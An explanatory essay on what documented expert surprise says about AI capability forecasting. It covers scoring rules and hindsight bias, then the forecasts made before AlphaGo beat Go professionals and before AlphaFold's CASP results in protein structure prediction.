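# What Documented Moments of Expert Surprise Reveal About AI Capability Forecasting

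## What counts as expert surprise, and how is it measured?

AI capability forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and by when. Since the mid-2010s, AI results in board games, biology, image-making, language and mathematics have surprised people who knew those fields well, and many of them said so in public. Expert surprise means an outcome that someone with relevant knowledge had given a low probability, or says they did not expect. A dated document can show whether someone gave a low probability, but the only evidence of what someone expected is often their own word, given after the event.

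A case from early 2026 shows how much such a word leaves unspecified. Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, had spent several weeks on a puzzle about a network of m × m × m points, each with three one-way links leading out of it. He wanted to know whether the links can always be divided into three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) opens with "Shock! Shock!" and reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, had just solved the puzzle. (A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, from which developers build chatbots and software agents.) Knuth's friend Filip Stappers had given the model the question and coached it. After about an hour and 31 attempts, it found a construction that worked for every odd m Stappers tried, from 3 to 101. Knuth then proved that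 the construction works for all odd m, and conceded that he needed to "revise my opinions" about generative AI.

### Surprise at what?

It is unclear from the note which part of this shocked Knuth. He may have thought a language model incapable of such work, or thought it possible but not by February 2026. Some of his pleasure came from learning that the conjecture had a nice solution, and he would have been just as glad to hear that from a student.

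Distinguishing these kinds of surprise is useful because each is evidence against a different belief. Surprise at a capability is evidence against a view about what AI systems can do at all. An expert surprised by timing may have been wrong only about the date. An expert can also foresee a result and its rough date but expect a different method to produce it, or expect it to require far more resources, such as training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train an AI system.

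Surprise at a system's popularity is also different from surprise at its capabilities. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following April Knuth (2023) was listing it among "today's popular recreations". The company had already been selling access to closely related models for months, so a forecaster could have been right about what the model could do and still have missed how many people would want to talk to it. ChatGPT's rapid adoption reflects its users, price and packaging, and is weak evidence about whether anyone misjudged the technology.

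### Three grades of evidence

The strongest evidence of surprise is a forecast recorded before the outcome was known, with a date or probability that others can check. Metaculus' essay *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* gives a good example from the Metaculus website, where volunteers register such predictions. Before the program AlphaStar beat a professional player of the strategy game StarCraft, the site's users expected such a win in about 18 months. On the day it happened, 24 January 2019, they still expected it to be six months away. The record shows the direction of their error and roughly its size.

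But if the forecast date was the crowd's median, users had given an even chance to an earlier date. Without the spread of their guesses, we can't tell whether January 2019 was a mild or a large surprise. Forecasting records also have gaps. In 2016, Metaculus asked a short-horizon question about poker with three or more players, which resolved as no. Nobody asked again before the breakthrough two years later, so there is no forecast to compare with it.

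Informal earlier expectations, such as a remark in a lecture or a letter, are weaker evidence because they give no number or deadline. Knuth's 2023 letter is an example. He had a graduate student put twenty questions to ChatGPT, called the replies "extremely impressive", ranked the prose above almost everything people write, and noted with some relish that the answer about binomial coefficients was wrong. The letter shows what he thought of ChatGPT at the time, but it contains no prediction of what such systems would do in mathematics by 2026, so nobody can score it against later results.

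Another kind of evidence is a statement made only after the event, such as Knuth's "Shock! Shock!" It is good evidence of his reaction, and better than most such statements, because he wrote it a day after hearing the news. But it doesn't show whether he would have said 1% or 30% if asked in January. Quite possibly he had never considered the question, in which case he had no forecast to get wrong.

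### Calibration, Brier score and surprisal

Where probabilities do exist, three measures help. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Take all the events to which a forecaster gave probability p and count how many happened:

observed frequency at p = (events given p that happened) ÷ (all events given p)

A forecaster is well calibrated if, at every level of probability, the share of events that happen is close to the probability the forecaster gave them. For example, about one in five of the events given 20% should happen. Even a good forecaster should therefore be surprised sometimes. Events given 5% should happen about one time in twenty, and if they never do, the forecaster has been giving them too high a probability. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster made a mistake, so judging a forecaster requires many forecasts with known outcomes.

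Those are scarce for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, lists the shortage among the field's main weaknesses. Many forecasts depend on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems and compare them over time. According to the report, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that scores get too close to the top to distinguish between systems. A benchmark that is useful for such a short time leaves a short record.

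Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. Someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration and is no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score deals with this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a way to grade weather forecasters that would not tempt them to state something other than what they believed. For yes-or-no questions the usual modern form is

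Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability given to "yes" on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Honesty pays because a forecaster who believes q but states p can expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q.

Brier's formula adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "yes" and "no", so its values are twice as large as when only one outcome is counted. On that scale, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% each time would have scored 0.42. A score means little until it is compared with what a simple rule like this would have scored on the same questions.

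Surprisal measures how unexpected a single outcome was:

surprisal = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. An outcome given a 50% chance carries 1 bit, one given 10% about 3.3, and one given 1% about 6.6. For outcomes that someone had nearly ruled out, surprisal is a better measure than the squared gap between forecast and outcome. When an event happens, the squared gap is 0.980 for a person who gave it 1% and 0.998 for a person who gave it 0.1%, while the surprisal is 6.6 bits for the first and 10.0 for the second. Surprisal is infinite for anyone who had said the event was impossible.

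In an invented example of how the scores work, Joan and Karl forecast whether, by the end of the year, an AI system will score above 80% on a certain benchmark, prove a certain theorem and beat a certain champion.

| Question | Outcome | Joan | Karl | Joan's squared gap | Karl's squared gap | Joan's surprisal (bits) | Karl's surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | yes | 90% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
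| Theorem | yes | 10% | 40% | 0.81 | 0.36 | 3.32 | 1.32 |
| Champion | no | 20% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.29** | **0.23** | **1.27** | **0.93** |

Joan was closer to the truth than Karl on two of the three questions, but she scores worse on both measures because she was so confident that the theorem would stay unproved. She also scores worse than someone who answered 50% to every question, which would have given 0.25 and 1 bit. If the theorem had stayed unproved, her Brier score would have been 0.02 and Karl's 0.16. Three questions are far too few to separate skill from luck.

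### Why a collection of quotations is a biased sample

Suppose 400 specialists each follow a different open problem and give AI a 5% chance of solving it this year. If their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, AI will solve about 20 of the problems. A reporter can then collect sincere statements of astonishment from 20 leading experts. Together these will look like proof that the profession fails to anticipate AI's progress, because the other 380 specialists, whose problems are still open, have no surprise to report.

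Real selection is probably stronger than that. Journalists seek out astonished experts because astonishment makes a good story, and they rarely call researchers who expected the result about when it came. Overprecision is excessive certainty in one's own beliefs, and *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* argues that the surer people are of a prediction, the more surprised they are when it fails. The most quotable experts may therefore be the ones who had been most confident, which would make them a poor guide to what their colleagues thought. Company executives also have a commercial incentive to sound amazed by their products.

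Disappointments are rarely recorded, because a forecast date that passes without a result leaves no event to report. The Metaculus essay mentions one: the crowd's date for an AI to master the video game Montezuma's Revenge had passed two and a half years earlier without that happening. As the essay points out, a well-calibrated forecaster should overestimate progress about as often as underestimate it, and a record containing only cases of faster-than-expected progress cannot show whether forecasters do. The essay's own tally of nine fields found two clear surprises, one "kinda", three noes and three still undecided, but it warns that nobody had defined in advance what would count as a surprise.

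### Hindsight bias

Memory also distorts the record through hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) reports the founding experiments. Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar episode, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some were also told how it had ended, often falsely. Students who were not told an ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, the stated ending raised the probability students gave it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Asking students to answer as if they did not know the ending barely helped, leaving a gap of 9.2 points.

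In a companion study, *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) had students estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them, without warning, to recall their estimates. About three-quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months the share was 84%. Quite a few events that the students had originally rated very unlikely did happen, but their recalled estimates suggested that they had seldom been much surprised. This is a strong argument for written forecasts, because without the first questionnaire there would have been no record of the surprises.

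Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one success with 890 participants, in 2021, and two later failures. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that the same 2021 project also found the bias in people's judgments of experimental results, a situation closer to that of a scientist reading about a new AI system. The wider literature provides strong evidence that the effect exists, though its size in any one case is uncertain. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that studies have found it in many different settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

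Hindsight pushes people towards "I knew it all along", which may make an expert's admission of surprise more believable, but only up to a point. Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, reported that very unexpected events can reverse this bias, leading people to overstate how little they foresaw. Mark and Mellor, in *we don′t expect it happened*, rejected that reading, partly because the supposed reversal appeared in ratings of a product's quality. Both tendencies may operate in the same person. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants who had learned an outcome rated it as less foreseeable than before, while their memory of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome.

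The effect of surprise on hindsight bias seems to depend largely on whether people find an explanation for the outcome. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, conclude from a review of the research that a surprising outcome strengthens the bias only if people find a coherent explanation that resolves the surprise. Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, Defense, or Making Sense*, similarly links less bias to surprise that remains after people have looked for an explanation. A note written the next morning, like Knuth's, therefore deserves more trust than an interview given five years later, when people in the field can explain why the method had to work.

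The same caution applies to anyone who looks back at the data. Fischhoff's students also rated how relevant each fact in the story was, and their ratings depended on which ending they had been told. That British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed important to readers who believed the British had won, and much less so to those who believed the Gurkhas had. Someone who already knows the result can make the same mistake with a chart of AI progress, by noticing the curve that pointed to it and overlooking the curves that pointed elsewhere. A fair test of whether an outcome was foreseeable has to use figures that were available beforehand and extrapolate them with a method that wasn't chosen because it gives the right answer.

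## Could Go experts have foreseen AlphaGo?

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London AI company DeepMind, became the first to beat a professional at the full game without a head start. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive. Some people who knew computer Go well had thought this was about ten years away, while others had expected it much sooner. Which group had better grounds for their forecast depends on which years one uses to measure earlier progress, and on whether one counts the money and staff that a company like Google could commit to the project.

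### Why chess methods failed at Go

A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, producing a tree of possible games. It can't follow most branches to the end, so it stops some moves ahead and scores the positions there with a formula. A crude formula works well in chess. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) described the usual one, in which a pawn counts 1, a rook 5 and a queen 9, with adjustments for where the pieces stand. Earlier that year, IBM's Deep Blue had used this kind of search and scoring to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

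Both halves of the method fail in Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, says a Go player has about 250 legal moves a turn in a game of about 150 moves, while a chess player has about 35 in a game of about 80. With b moves a turn and d turns, there are roughly bᵈ possible games, which comes to about 10¹²³ for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. No machine could search all the possible games of either, but a chess program can search far enough ahead to be useful. The New York Times calculated that a Go program as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead, even after discarding most lines of play.

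The search would have been little use anyway, because nobody had a good formula for scoring the positions it reached. Go stones are all identical, and one stone can decide whether a large group survives. Strong players see this at a glance but often can't explain how.

In the mid-2000s programmers found a way to do without the formula. The French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced the method, Monte Carlo tree search, in his program Crazy Stone. It plays the game out to the end many times with random moves and counts how often each candidate move leads to a win. It runs more of these playouts on the moves that are doing well, so it searches promising lines most deeply. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) reports that programs improved dramatically at first and more slowly over the next few years. By 2014 the best programs played at the level of strong amateurs.

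### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting very large sets of numbers. One of them, the policy network, assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from online games between strong players, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. The search can use these probabilities to skip most of the 250 moves.

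A second copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, shifting towards moves that won, and eventually beat the original in more than 80% of games. DeepMind used the improved player to produce training data for the value network, which estimates from a position alone who will win. Each of the 30 million training positions came from a different game. When Silver and colleagues had tried whole games, in which neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share a result, the network memorised the outcomes.

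The search combines the two. From each position s, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) ÷ (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result the move has produced so far, P the policy network's probability for it, and N the number of times the search has already tried it. The program therefore starts with moves that a good human might play, and drifts towards moves that have worked. When it reaches a new position it scores it as

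V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one quick playout, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An even mixture, with λ at 0.5, worked best. The program feeds V back into the averages along the path, repeats the process thousands of times, and plays the move it has tried most often.

### What people had predicted

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Implied year |
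|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go enthusiast | 1997 | perhaps a hundred years, "maybe even longer" | 2097 or later |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer | 2007 | about ten years | 2017 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | four years, from the trend | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | "maybe ten years" | 2024 |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | about a decade, if programs kept gaining one amateur rank a year | 2024 |
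| Michael Bowling, computer scientist | 2015 | five years at most | 2020 or earlier |

None of them gave a probability. Hut based his forecast on the programs of 1997, which he thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat after a few months' practice. Coulom was answering a reporter from Wired just after Crazy Stone, given a four-stone head start, had beaten a professional, and he added that he didn't like making predictions. Only Yamashita and Bostrom worked from a measured rate of progress, and their dates were nine years apart. Hsu came close on timing but wrongly expected Monte Carlo techniques to play no significant part.

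Hut's forecast missed by many more years than Coulom's, but relative to the period each man was looking at, the two misses were about equally bad. Neither man necessarily thought in terms of probabilities, but suppose each meant his figure as an even chance, and thought the breakthrough equally likely in every year until it came. Coulom was then giving about a 13% chance to a win within two years, and Hut about a 12% chance to a win within nineteen, so both outcomes carry about 3 bits of surprisal.

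David Levy's forecast may be the most instructive failure, because he had a good record. A former Scottish chess champion, he had won a famous bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and had predicted that 1997 would be the first year a program won a match against a reigning world champion. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he recalls telling anyone who would listen that Go programs would reach world-champion level in about 2035. He argued that Go experts can't explain why one position is better than another, so programmers couldn't extract the knowledge they needed. The premise was sound, but he missed that a network could learn from the experts' moves without anybody explaining them.

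### The matches and the reactions

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, from 5 to 9 October 2015. It won all five formal games but lost two of five informal games with shorter time limits. The result became public only in January 2016, when Silver and colleagues described it as a feat "previously believed to be at least a decade away". They cite three works for this claim: an article on game-playing programs from 2000, a survey of computer Go from 2002, and the Wired piece that quoted Coulom. The first two are too old to show what experts believed shortly before the match, and anyone who said in 2002 that the feat was at least a decade away was right. The only recent evidence they cite is one hedged remark in the Wired piece.

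Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that he lost 4–1, winning only the fourth game. After the second game he told reporters he was speechless, and after the third he apologised and said he had misjudged the program's abilities. Fan Hui, who was watching, said AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was not a human move. The October games gave Lee some basis for his confidence, and he may well have been right about the version of AlphaGo that played them, but DeepMind then had five more months to improve the program.

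People who put numbers on the match were less surprised. On the eve of the first game, the crowd at the forecasting website Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance, and Metaculus stood at 64%. At those odds, the win carried only about 0.6 bits of surprise. Yet years later the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remembered superforecasters, people chosen for their strong records in forecasting tournaments, as having given AlphaGo about 20%. He may have had particular individuals in mind, but that figure implies a much bigger surprise than the crowds' recorded forecasts do.

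### The experts who expected it sooner

Soon after the Fan Hui announcement, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disputed the claim that AlphaGo had surprised the experts. He knew of no rigorous attempt to survey expert opinion on the future of computer Go. He and others had said on Twitter, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. About a year earlier, colleagues of Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, had generally agreed at a gathering he attended that a concerted effort by Google or a similar organization could speed up progress. Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage at a conference in 2015 that success was at most five years away.

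This shows that expert opinion was divided, but not how evenly, because Brundage was naming people who agreed with him. He also reported Bowling's answer only after the result was known. The tweets are better evidence because they are dated, though "too pessimistic" could mean anything from one year to nine.

### What the ratings pointed to

Go programs had been playing people online for years, which left a record of their strength. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Zen, one of the best programs, had gained nearly one amateur rank (dan) a year on the KGS Go server since 2009. In an older series of contests, the head start that the best programs needed against strong young players shrank by a little under one stone a year on average, but the progress was uneven. The head start fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, and in another period it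 didn't change for three years.

Bostrom's figure of a decade follows from that rate, but the rate had dropped by 2015. Zen had reached 5 dan by 2011, and Silver and colleagues list both Zen and Crazy Stone at 6 dan four years later. Brundage noticed both the slowdown and a new burst of progress in the weeks before AlphaGo's win.

The size of AlphaGo's jump can be put on the same scale by using Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players gives the stronger one's expected share of wins. A gap of 230 points means 79%, and corresponds to about one amateur rank on KGS. In DeepMind's own tournament Crazy Stone rated 1,929, AlphaGo on a single machine 2,890, and AlphaGo on a large cluster 3,140. Dividing the gaps by 230 gives 4.2 ranks for the single machine and 5.3 for the cluster. How many years of normal progress that equals depends on what one calls normal:

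| Earlier rate of progress | Jump on one machine | Jump on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| One rank a year (roughly 2009–13) | 4 years | 5 years |
| One rank every two years (a compromise) | 8 years | 11 years |
| One rank in four years (2011–15) | 17 years | 21 years |

The bottom row is based on two data points and whole-number ranks, so it could easily be off by half. Still, a forecaster in mid-2015 who trusted the most recent data would have been less accurate than one who used the older, faster trend.

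This matters for the argument over whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity, a jump ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement, and leaves the choice of past trend to judgment. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) AI Impacts (2019) calls a jump "substantial" from ten years and "large" from a hundred. AlphaGo's jump isn't substantial on the top row of the table, where it resembles the 2008 jump in chess ratings, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts at four years. It is clearly substantial on the bottom row, but not large on any row. ARK Invest's *alphago beating lee sedol* puts AlphaGo's jump at ten years, though ARK is an investment firm with an interest in dramatic technology.

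AI Impacts didn't settle the matter in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, which quotes the group's list of promising research projects. The list includes Go ratings, "adjusted for hardware", as a particularly important case to check.

Both sides in the wider debate about sudden progress have cited Go as evidence. Yudkowsky, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, argued that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology yet broke the trend in playing strength. Grace (2020) wrote in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs needed more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Both claims can be true, since progress could have been slow for most of that time and fast at the end.

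### Hardware, new methods and money

AlphaGo ran on powerful machines, but this explains little of the jump. Grace reported that doubling a Go program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, with the gain shrinking each time. Even at a steady 100 points per doubling, an older program would have needed nearly 800 times the computing power to close the 961-point gap. AlphaGo's results fit this pattern. Moving from one machine to the cluster, which had 22 times as many graphics processors, added only 250 points, and cutting the single machine from eight graphics processors to two lowered its rating by 152. With only one graphics processor, however, the rating fell to 2,181, about a rank above Crazy Stone.

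So most of the improvement came from better methods, some of which were already public. In 2015 two teams published neural networks that chose moves from the board position alone, without search. One team included David Silver and Aja Huang, who later led the AlphaGo paper. Its network won 11% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which simulated 100,000 continuations before every move. The other team, Clark and Storkey, won 12% against a slightly weaker opponent.

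Results like these did not show up on a chart of the best programs, because the networks lost nearly nine games in ten. But putting such a network inside a tree search was a natural next step, and Silver and colleagues later measured how much it helped. AlphaGo rated 1,457 with playouts but neither network, and 2,416 with only the policy network added, well above Crazy Stone. The two papers were a good reason to allow for a much earlier date, but they did not show that AlphaGo was coming, because nobody outside DeepMind could have known the 2,416 figure in the summer of 2015, and DeepMind's network was better than the published ones. Coulom and Bostrom had made their forecasts before either paper appeared.

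The forecasts also failed to account for an increase in effort. One or two people or a university group wrote most of the programs in Grace's survey, whereas 20 people worked on AlphaGo, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. Training the first policy network alone took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. Brundage thought that AlphaGo may have come a few years earlier than the old trend predicted, but that a trend fitted to small teams with modest hardware was the wrong one to use once a large company was involved. Levy similarly attributed his own mistake to not foreseeing that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, would take up Go.

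This defence is risky because someone who adjusts the trend for effort after seeing the result can explain away almost any jump. To adjust it in advance, a forecaster would have needed to estimate how likely a large company was to take Go seriously and how much that would speed up progress. Champandard's colleagues had a rough idea of the speedup, but there seems to be no record of anyone estimating the likelihood. By late 2015, Google and Facebook were both investing heavily in Go, so the likelihood hardly needed estimating, and a forecast of ten more years was very hard to defend.

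## Did AlphaFold break the trend in protein structure prediction?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The order of the amino acids largely determines the shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order cheaply from DNA. Finding the shape requires experiments that can take years, such as growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it. Researchers had therefore spent half a century trying to compute the shape from the order.

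DeepMind entered the main contest in protein structure prediction in 2018, two years after its Go program beat Lee Sedol, and won on its first attempt with a program called AlphaFold. In 2020 it won with a rebuilt version, AlphaFold 2, by so much that the organisers announced a solution to the problem. Forecasters had better data here than in Go, because the contest had tested programs on fresh problems every two years since 1994. A few used that data to make predictions after seeing the first AlphaFold.

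### The contest and its score

In the early 1990s several groups reported successes that did not carry over to practical use. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) suggests that some of these were "postdiction", in which researchers predicted structures they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to rule this out. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose shapes nobody has yet published and send them to the contestants, who usually have three weeks to reply. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing which team made each prediction. In the hardest class, free modelling, the protein has no detectable relative of known shape that a program could copy.

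The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the experimental one as closely as possible and calculate

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (An ångström is about two-thirds of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.) If the four percentages are 50, 70, 85 and 95, the prediction scores 75.

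According to Lupas and colleagues, a score of about 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right as well. They put models built from experimental data at about 95, while others consider any score above 90 comparable to experiment. CASP explains on its website that a score of 100 is practically unreachable because the experiments also contain errors.

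### How the scores rose

Most of the progress before 2020 came from one idea, co-evolution. Suppose two amino acids lie far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other shrinks, so the two tend to evolve together. Researchers can line up the sequences of a protein's relatives from many species and infer that positions that vary together are probably in contact. With enough contacts, only a few shapes remain plausible.

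For a long time this worked badly, because two positions can also vary together when both touch a third. From about 2010, new statistical methods analyzed all pairs at once and could separate direct links from indirect ones. Neural networks then improved on these methods. The middle column of the table gives the share of the best team's most confident contact predictions that were correct. Most of these figures come from Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

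| Contest | Correct contacts | Best team's typical GDT on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | about 20% | no sustained rise |
| 2014 | 27% | slight rise |
| 2016 | 47% | about 40 |
| 2018 | 70% | 59 (AlphaFold) |
| 2020 | – | 87 (AlphaFold 2) |

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 across all the proteins in the 2020 contest and 87 on the hardest class. People sometimes confuse the two figures. It produced the best model for 88 of the 97 proteins, whereas the first AlphaFold did so for only about a third of the proteins in its contest.

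### What DeepMind added

The first AlphaFold was a co-evolution program. Senior, Evans and colleagues, in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, describe how a neural network guided it by predicting the distances between pairs of amino acids, where most earlier programs had predicted only whether two of them touched. For each pair the network gave a probability to every range of distances. The program then assigned any candidate shape a cost, roughly

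V = −Σ log(P(dᵢⱼ) ÷ P₀(dᵢⱼ))

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between amino acids i and j in that shape, P is the network's probability for that distance, and P₀ is the probability without knowledge of the sequence. Improbable distances make V larger. Starting from a rough shape, the program adjusted the chain little by little to lower V plus some terms from physics.

AlphaFold 2 used the same evolutionary record as earlier programs but extracted more from it. Those programs first reduced the aligned sequences to a summary of which pairs of positions varied together, which discarded any pattern involving three or more positions. AlphaFold 2 kept the sequences themselves and applied attention, a technique from language processing in which a network calculates how much weight to give each part of its input. It built a provisional map of distances from the weighted sequences, used the map to reweight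 the sequences, and repeated this many times. Another network then turned the result into coordinates. DeepMind trained all the parts together, so an error in the final shape led to corrections at every earlier stage.

For the hardest proteins in 2020, the next-best teams' predictions had a median score of about 62, slightly above the first AlphaFold's score and about 25 points below AlphaFold 2's. Those teams had the same evolutionary data, and DeepMind had explained its 2018 method in enough detail for them to copy it. The 25-point gap is therefore a fair, if rough, estimate of what the new design and DeepMind's engineering added together. AlphaFold 2 still worked from alignments of related sequences, so attention did not replace co-evolution.

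### "What just happened?"

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who had entered his own program in the 2018 contest, wrote the fullest account of how the field reacted, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He reports that a colleague asked him "What just happened?" and that most academics he spoke to felt the same. He then measured the surprise, finding that the runner-up had improved on the previous contest by almost exactly the average gain of 2012–16, and AlphaFold by about 1.8 times that average.

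That puts the first AlphaFold only about a year and a half ahead of the recent trend. AlQuraishi noted that the field had gained about as many points between 2014 and 2016, with almost no press coverage. Much of the shock in 2018 was about who had won, and he admitted to a "melancholy" mood on the way to the conference.

In Go, a few people with modest hardware had set the old trend, so a large company's arrival could explain a jump. AlQuraishi rejected that explanation for protein structure prediction, where about ten people had beaten dozens of groups with perhaps a few hundred researchers in total. He blamed the way academics worked. The contest had become the field's main deadline, so groups hid their methods from one another for two years at a time. Jinbo Xu's group had independently learned to predict distances, while Yang Zhang's group had a very good program for folding a chain once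 it had the contacts. Together they might have rivalled AlphaFold, but neither knew what the other had. University groups also employed almost no professional software engineers. He criticized drug companies even more harshly for spending almost nothing on the problem.

He guessed that about half of AlphaFold's advantage came from a few simple ideas, so he expected academic groups to improve substantially soon. The other teams' score of 62 in 2020 supports his prediction.

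### Forecasts made between the contests

AlQuraishi's 2018 essay also contains a forecast. If the trend continued with AlphaFold included, he wrote, the average score might reach about 85 by 2022, two contests later, and the problem of predicting the overall fold could then be called solved. He gave no probability. He saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and thought people might have left the conference too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

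Two other dated forecasts agree with AlQuraishi's, but neither is independent, so it is safest to count all three as one. The blogger automatic-ally, working from AlQuraishi's essay, noted in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018) that the score had risen from 40 to about 58, which left room for only about two more gains of that size. *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (KDnuggets, 2019) estimated that reaching 85 would take about four years.

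Forecasting sites add little evidence. One Metaculus question was about whether a breakthrough would happen before 2031, with the threshold set at a score of 90. The distant deadline is a problem because someone who expected the breakthrough in 2020 and someone who expected it in 2029 could both have answered 95%. The Metaculus essay on AI milestones lists protein folding as no surprise, but only because its author thought the question had come too late for users to be surprised.

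### Reactions in 2020

The assessors saw AlphaFold 2's predictions months before the public did, under the label "group 427". At a meeting in August 2020, one of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that the group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Andrei Lupas, another assessor, tested for cheating with a protein from a microbe's cell membrane. His laboratory had X-ray data on the protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so there was no known answer to copy. The laboratory readily solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's model as a starting point.

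The results became public on 30 November 2020. "This is a big deal," Moult said in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. Lupas and colleagues wrote the following May that no one had been prepared for the results. DeepMind (2020), which selected the comments it published, included one from the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field" would have predicted. None of the dated forecasts above put the advance anywhere near decades away, though biologists who did not follow the contest may well have expected it to take that long.

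AlQuraishi's testimony is again the most useful, because we can compare it with his earlier statements. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), he recalls hearing that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved and assuming that this meant a median of around 80. A few days later he learned that it was 92.4. Some people on Twitter credited him with having predicted this in 2018, but he replied that he "most certainly had not". He had expected the overall folds to be right by 2022, but most proteins to score above 90 only in the late 2020s. He had never written down the expectation about scores above 90, so it is weaker evidence than his forecast of 85.

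### Should 2020 have surprised someone who had seen 2018?

Past scores allow a rough test. If the first AlphaFold's gain of 18 points was 1.8 times the average, the average was about 10 points per contest. AlQuraishi's line, from 58 in 2018 to 85 in 2022, rises by 13 or 14 points per contest. Each row of the table extends one of these rates to 2020, when AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins.

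| Trend extended | Expected score in 2020 | AlphaFold 2 early by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–16 rate, starting from 2016 | 60 | 5 years |
| 2012–16 rate, starting from AlphaFold's 2018 score | 69 | 4 years |
| AlQuraishi's line | 72 | 2 years |
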